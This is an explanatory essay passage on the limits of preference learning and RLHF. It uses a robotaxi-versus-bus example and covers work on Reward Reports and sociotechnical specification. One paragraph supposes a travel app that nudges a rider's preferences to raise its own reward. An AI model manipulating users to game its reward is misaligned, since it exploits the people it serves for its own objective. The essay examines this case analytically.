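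The paper lists four assumptions that the method inherits from theory: that human preferences exist, that people can measure all of them, that a higher reward means better behaviour, and that a best solution exists. It adds six "presumptions" that practitioners rely on without stating. Three of these apply directly to the towns above: that pairwise choices are a good enough basis for human values, that one model can represent many people by aggregating their choices, and that shifts in preference over time and between contexts do no serious harm.

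Lambert and colleagues report that, in the literature they reviewed, reward models agreed with human raters only about 60 to 75 per cent of the time. They ask whether disagreement among raters is noise or information, and whether paid raters express their own values or follow the company's instructions. They ran no experiments, so they can't say how much damage each presumption does.

Direct preference optimization, which was new when the paper appeared, is now common. The paper noted that this method would make a model's values harder to inspect by removing the separate reward model, though it might also remove a source of error. With verifiable rewards, reinforcement learning has returned to problems where success is clearly defined and its old assumptions hold. For other problems, the most challenged assumption is that one model can represent everyone. The bibliography of Lambert's later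 book lists 2024 work on individual and multicultural feedback, social choice, and reward models that adapt to each user.

### Preferences that move

A separate reward model for each user would handle the divided town, but not a user whose values change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's values can adapt to what is available, drift, or change through learning and reflection. People can also deliberately set out to value something new, as someone might practise an art to learn to appreciate it.

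Changes in preference are easiest to handle when they come from learning. If a rider likes the bus only because they are mistaken about the timetable, the machine can aim at what they would want if they knew the correct times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. But it gives no guidance when neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed, and the problem is harder when the machine itself causes the change.

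Suppose a rider now values a bus trip at 1 and a robotaxi trip at 0, but after months of nudging from a travel app would value the robotaxi at 2 and the bus at 0. If the app is designed to maximise how much the rider values each trip at the time they take it, nudging raises its reward from 1 to 2. If it is designed to maximise the rider's original preferences, nudging doesn't raise its reward, but it will keep recommending the bus even after the rider has changed their mind for good reasons of their own. Combining the earlier and later preferences into one reward requires someone to choose how much weight each gets, as if they belonged to different people.

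A machine could track the rider's preferences perfectly from day to day and still have no way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. To avoid bad influence, it would have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes in preference, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is not obvious how to do that. This is a better example of indeterminacy than the bus line, because even a complete record of what the rider wanted at every moment would not show which changes were legitimate.

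### Learning several value systems at once

A machine could learn several reward functions if one is too few for a society. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, tried this on data from Switzerland, where 388 train travellers had each chosen between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The algorithm learned how well each route served three values (time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort), sorted the travellers into groups, and gave each group its own weights for those values.

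A single set of weights matched 80.7 per cent of an average traveller's choices, and three sets matched 84.5 per cent. About 262 travellers went into a group that cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 into one that put time first, and 38 into one that put cost first. These groups seem to reflect real differences between travellers, because trip purpose varied between them even though the algorithm had no data on why people were travelling. In the time group, 23 per cent were on business, against 9 per cent of the whole sample, and shoppers were about twice as common in the cost group.

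However, the gain over a single set of weights is under four percentage points, and the "comfort" value may not measure comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where a route had only one of these advantages, they left the comparison to be learned by the model. With a single group, the model put nearly all its weight on comfort, and they suspect that it was exploiting this freedom.

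A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to sequences of actions. The researchers tested it only on simulated people, 15 in a firefighting task and 28 in a driving task. The learned value systems matched 96.8 per cent of their preferences in the firefighting task and 90.8 per cent in the driving task. The algorithm found four or five groups in the firefighting task, where the researchers had built in five value systems, and between four and six in the driving task, where they had built in fourteen.

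These results concern uncertainty. In the simulations, the researchers set the right answer in advance and checked how much of it the algorithm recovered. In both studies, they chose the list of values, assumed that people largely agree on what each value means, and treated each person's values as a weighted sum. Agreement on meaning is doubtful even for train travel, since a traveller in a wheelchair might call a route comfortable if it has no steps, however often the trains run. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption that people share these meanings may fail in multicultural societies.

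Both studies also define a person's value system as a ranking in which any two options can be compared, with ties allowed. The method could therefore sort the divided town into bus supporters and robotaxi supporters, which a standard reward model cannot do. It would fail in the torn town because it would have to record parity as a tie. A tie implies that residents would choose the robotaxi once it became slightly cheaper, but they would still be torn. A Swiss planner who used the method would learn that 262 of the 388 travellers care most about comfort, but would still have to decide what to do for the other 126.

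## How sociotechnical specification is meant to fill the gap

Gilbert proposes sociotechnical specification as a way to make decisions like the Swiss planner's. The term has two definitions, both from 2021, which differ in who does the work.

In his dissertation, Gilbert asks designers to identify the essential features of related activities, so that someone modelling driving also considers how it fits with walking, cycling and the rest of city life. One chapter lists six areas in which designers of self-driving cars should track side effects: mobility, the environment, local communities' needs, infrastructure, commerce and traffic law. It proposes an index of these effects, similar to the Human Development Index, which led development economists to look beyond GDP to life expectancy and education.

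Transport planners manage feedback, or how the cars and everything around them affect one another. Gilbert compares a fleet to a stop sign because both shape how everyone uses the road, and cites simulations in which self-driving cars could control highway bottlenecks once they made up a tenth of traffic. Planners could, for example, certify firms that act in the public interest. A public utilities commission then decides what the roads are for, with help from the public. Gilbert also proposes a new institution, the AI clinic, to foster all three kinds of deliberation while people build real systems.

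Dobbe and colleagues use the term more broadly, to mean a definition of whom a system should serve, what it is for, and how people will evaluate it and hold it to account. Developers help stakeholders work this out but can't do it alone. The dissertation uses the term in both senses because it includes a version of their article as a chapter. Only the broader sense covers the decisions about inclusion and purpose that preference learning doesn't settle.

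### Taking a robotaxi fleet through the cycle

Dobbe and colleagues describe development as a cycle of four stages, in which developers return to earlier stages as problems come up. Their description is general, but a case from Gilbert's dissertation can make it concrete. A robotaxi fleet has run safely in a suburb for several years. The firm wants to expand downtown, including to luxury shops, and local businesses support the plan. Some planners fear it will disrupt buses that poorer commuters need to reach jobs and groceries. The firm then offers to build the bus routes into a larger service, but nobody knows whether that would be affordable or workable. Gilbert leaves the case open and doesn't apply the cycle to it, but the stages might go as follows.

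The first stage is also called sociotechnical specification. Developers and stakeholders decide what the problem is, who takes part, who is responsible for what, and how they will reach decisions. They face a dilemma between inclusion and resolution, because adding people makes an agreement more legitimate but harder to reach. The firm and its suburban customers could quickly agree on a route downtown. Including bus riders would take longer and might change the question from how robotaxis should get downtown to how people without cars should get to work.

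Dobbe and colleagues say that at this point the group must resolve anything that would prevent the system from operating successfully and leave the rest for stakeholders to judge later. But robotaxis can run smoothly after a bus line closes. If "successful" means only that the cars run, this rule postpones the question the planners are worried about.

At the second stage, featurization, developers choose what information the model will represent, and stakeholders challenge their assumptions. A model can leave out something people care about ("underfeaturized," in the article's terms) or represent the wrong things ("misfeaturized"). The fleet's model might record the time and fare of each trip but not whether the passenger was going to work or to a boutique. Developers could try to fix this by guessing riders' incomes from their addresses, but that would misjudge some people and intrude on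 others. If the group still can't agree, Dobbe and colleagues want it to keep the option of not building the system.

Engineers and experts in the field then tune the system and decide how to test it. The article calls this stage "optimization" and its dilemma "verification or validation." Engineers usually explain verification as checking that they built the system right, and validation as checking that they built the right system. The article swaps these two phrases. In the usual sense, the fleet would pass verification if it met a target of reaching downtown within 25 minutes, but could still fail validation because commuters had lost their bus. "Dilemma" is too strong a word, since a team should do both, though the two compete for its time.

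In the last stage, integration, the system goes into use, and its operators must say how people can contest what it does and who is responsible for harm. Dobbe and colleagues borrow two terms from social theory, "exit" for leaving a service and "voice" for staying and trying to change it. They want operators to keep both possible, treating people as customers and as citizens. A suburban passenger who dislikes the robotaxi can go back to driving. A commuter whose bus service has ended can't leave in this way, and needs a voice in how the fleet operates despite never having been its customer. Exit can also weaken voice. If better-off passengers leave the bus for robotaxis, the people still on it may find it harder to get the city's attention.

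### What preference data would show

Suppose 1,000 people ride the bus line each day and it needs 800 to stay open. When robotaxis arrive, 300 riders switch, each gaining the equivalent of $3 a day. The line closes, and the other 700 lose the equivalent of $4 a day each. A preference learner could correctly infer from the riders' choices that 300 preferred the robotaxi and 700 the bus. But each rider was choosing how to travel that day, not whether to close the line.

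A better survey could ask about the closure directly. The city would then learn that the switchers gain $900 a day in total and the others lose $2,800, which is a strong reason to protect the bus. Preference learning would have supplied that reason, so a simple contrast between measurement and politics understates its value.

If the switchers gained $10 each, their total gain would be $3,000, and the closure would produce a net gain of $200. The switchers could in principle compensate everyone else and still be better off, but someone would have to make them do it. The city can't learn from the survey whether to require compensation, or whether any gain in convenience justifies leaving people without a way to buy food.

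In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) reject the idea that a firm could work all this out more efficiently by adjusting routes and prices than people could through boycotts or zoning laws. They argue that no firm has a complete list of what matters in a city beyond the physical road. People also use politics to work out what counts as a good outcome, and until they have done that, no one can say how far a service falls short of it.

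### Why dissent counts as information

Dobbe and colleagues define dissent as deliberate feedback that falls outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges the basis on which people agreed to a specification. Suppose 1,000 passengers rate the robotaxi out of five, and one adds that the form should have asked about the bus. The comment doesn't change the average rating, but the developers learn from it that they have been measuring the wrong thing, which further ratings could not have revealed.

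The idea comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who treats democratic decisions as experiments and objections to a law as evidence that it needs changing or scrapping. On this view, a firm that discourages complaints loses information it needs, even if most of the complaints are mistaken.

The article concludes that deliberation is "the goal of AI Safety, not just the procedure by which it is ensured". It argues that people's values will stay unsettled and that AI systems will keep changing the activities they enter, so no definition of "safe" will last. This is persuasive about how much disruption a city should accept in exchange for faster journeys, but less persuasive about whether a car's brakes work. A city could deliberate well and still approve a car that runs people over, so the car also has to be tested.

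### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turns part of this programme into a six-part template that developers can fill in. The right-hand column below gives invented entries for the robotaxi fleet.

| Part | What developers record | Possible entry for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when, and how to contact them | The firm and its launch date |
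| Optimization intent | Goals, what the reward measures, what else to monitor, known failures | Reward trip speed; monitor bus ridership |
| Institutional interface | Stakeholders, agencies involved, ways to contest decisions | Bus riders; appeals to the city |
| Implementation | How the reward, data and algorithm work | Trip records and routing method |
| Evaluation | Tests and the standards they must meet | Crash rates in simulation and on the road |
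| System maintenance | When to revise the report, and a log of changes | Review every six months |

A model card documents how a trained model performed at one point in time. Developers are supposed to keep revising a Reward Report, both on a schedule and when something important happens. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a revision could be triggered when a measure crosses a safety threshold or when a stakeholder group with the power to demand an audit makes a request. The city could require a review whenever bus ridership fell below 850, before it reached 800 and the line closed.

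The closure is an example of exogenous feedback, their term for a system changing the setting it works in. They think designers can never predict all such changes, so a report written only at launch would miss some.

The white paper by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues describes how people harmed by a system could use these records in court as "design receipts", linking the harm to a choice the developers made. It also describes how regulators could treat a fleet above a certain size as a common carrier, a business that has to serve everyone on fair terms. But the form can't itself make a firm change its system. One question on it is whether people can contest the system's decisions, and a firm could truthfully answer that they can't.

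The researchers worked through four examples: DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens, the traffic-control project Flow, and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Meta's team helped with the BlenderBot example, which included questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make the company take it offline, and who could veto its public operation.

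Meta's help shows that a developer was willing to cooperate, but not that it adopted the reports as routine practice. The paper names no company or regulator that has done so, and neither does the project's undated team page, Reward Reports, though a team page would not necessarily list users.

Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) later wrote in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* that Reward Reports can't track a system's performance on key measures over time. They suggest sorting continuous user feedback by standard measures and using the results to update each report. They model this proposal on HELM, a set of tests that scores language models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

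This would make thousands of comments manageable, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of dissent. A complaint that the robotaxis are putting an end to bus service doesn't clearly belong under any of the seven headings. If software files it under "fairness" and adds one to a count, the developers lose the part of the message that should have made them reconsider the specification, so someone would still need to read the comments that don't fit.

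### Who runs the process, and when does it stop?

Dobbe and colleagues want developers to open channels for stakeholders, but they note that a small number of companies control much of AI development. A company that picks the participants can pick people likely to agree with it, which brings back the problem of inclusion. The article itself reports concerns about the growing co-option of participatory design, which keeps the appearance of participation without the substance. For example, the robotaxi firm could privately decide to replace the bus, then hold six public meetings about where to put its pick-up points.

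They therefore call for democratic oversight with "teeth". The utilities commission in Gilbert's dissertation is a more promising convener than the firm, because it could refuse permission and invite bus riders without the firm's approval. The commission would have blind spots of its own, and the firm might gain undue influence over it.

A minority could still lose after a fair hearing. For example, 40 wheelchair users who depend on the bus's ramp could explain this at every meeting and still be outvoted. The power to demand an audit would help them show the harm but would not oblige anyone to stop it. Dobbe and colleagues say operators must treat people as citizens with guaranteed rights, including the right to dissent, but don't specify which other rights a majority could not override. Those protections would probably have to come from existing law, such as rules on disabled access.

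They also do not say what should end the deliberation. At the first stage, they ask participants to agree on how to make decisions, but this does not help if the participants disagree about that too. They quote the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who held that people never finally solve social problems and can only "re-solve" them again and again. Delay favours whatever arrangement is already in place. It would keep the bus running in Gilbert's city, but it would leave people in a suburb with no bus stranded for longer.

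A robotaxi runs on particular streets under particular authorities, but a language model used across the world has no obvious equivalent of the utilities commission. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, suggest dividing the problem into layers: a shared minimum that rules out serious harm, deception and coercion; local norms built on that minimum; and personal preferences within those limits. Different groups could then deliberate about different layers. They would first have to agree on what the shared minimum includes, and they may disagree most about that.

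### How much of this happens in practice

Dönmez and Falenska also reviewed 281 papers on sociotechnical alignment, published between 2022 and 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They use "sociotechnical alignment" to mean the social desirability of AI behaviour, which is broader than Gilbert's process of deciding with stakeholders. Annotators labelled each paper by the behaviour it aimed to produce, and most often chose "underspecified", the label for abstracts that did not make the aim clear.

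Closer reading of selected papers showed that researchers often failed to define whose judgments mattered or to justify their design choices with any theory. In a group of 75 papers, researchers treated alignment as combining and optimising preferences. They generally inferred social values from ratings and rarely stated them outright.

The annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so some papers may have stated their aims clearly in the body. The survey also covers only English-language research in one archive and doesn't cover what companies do privately. Even so, many of these papers about making AI socially desirable left unclear what that meant or for whom. Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers state what they are aligning, to what, and for whom. That would meet part of Gilbert's demand, although a researcher could state all three without consulting anyone.

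Evidence that sociotechnical specification improves outcomes is harder to find. Dobbe and colleagues call their framework conceptual, and the work on Reward Reports demonstrates a template without measuring its effects. A closer precedent is the environmental impact statement, which a 1970 law requires American agencies to prepare for major projects. Agencies also had to respond to every public comment, relevant or not. Mehta and colleagues cite research finding that this opened agencies that had been closed to outsiders.

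They also describe how the statements went wrong. Agencies assessed effects piecemeal, and the statements became a way to justify projects instead of holding anyone to account. The number of comments also grew. In 1977, the comments and replies for an oil storage project in a Texas salt dome filled fifteen pages, while a project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. Agencies rarely have the staff to deal with so many.

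Researchers could test the four-stage cycle directly in several cities considering similar robotaxi services. Some cities would go through the cycle while the others followed their usual permit process, and researchers would compare how easily poorer commuters got to work two years later. Neither Gilbert's dissertation nor the later papers report such a comparison.
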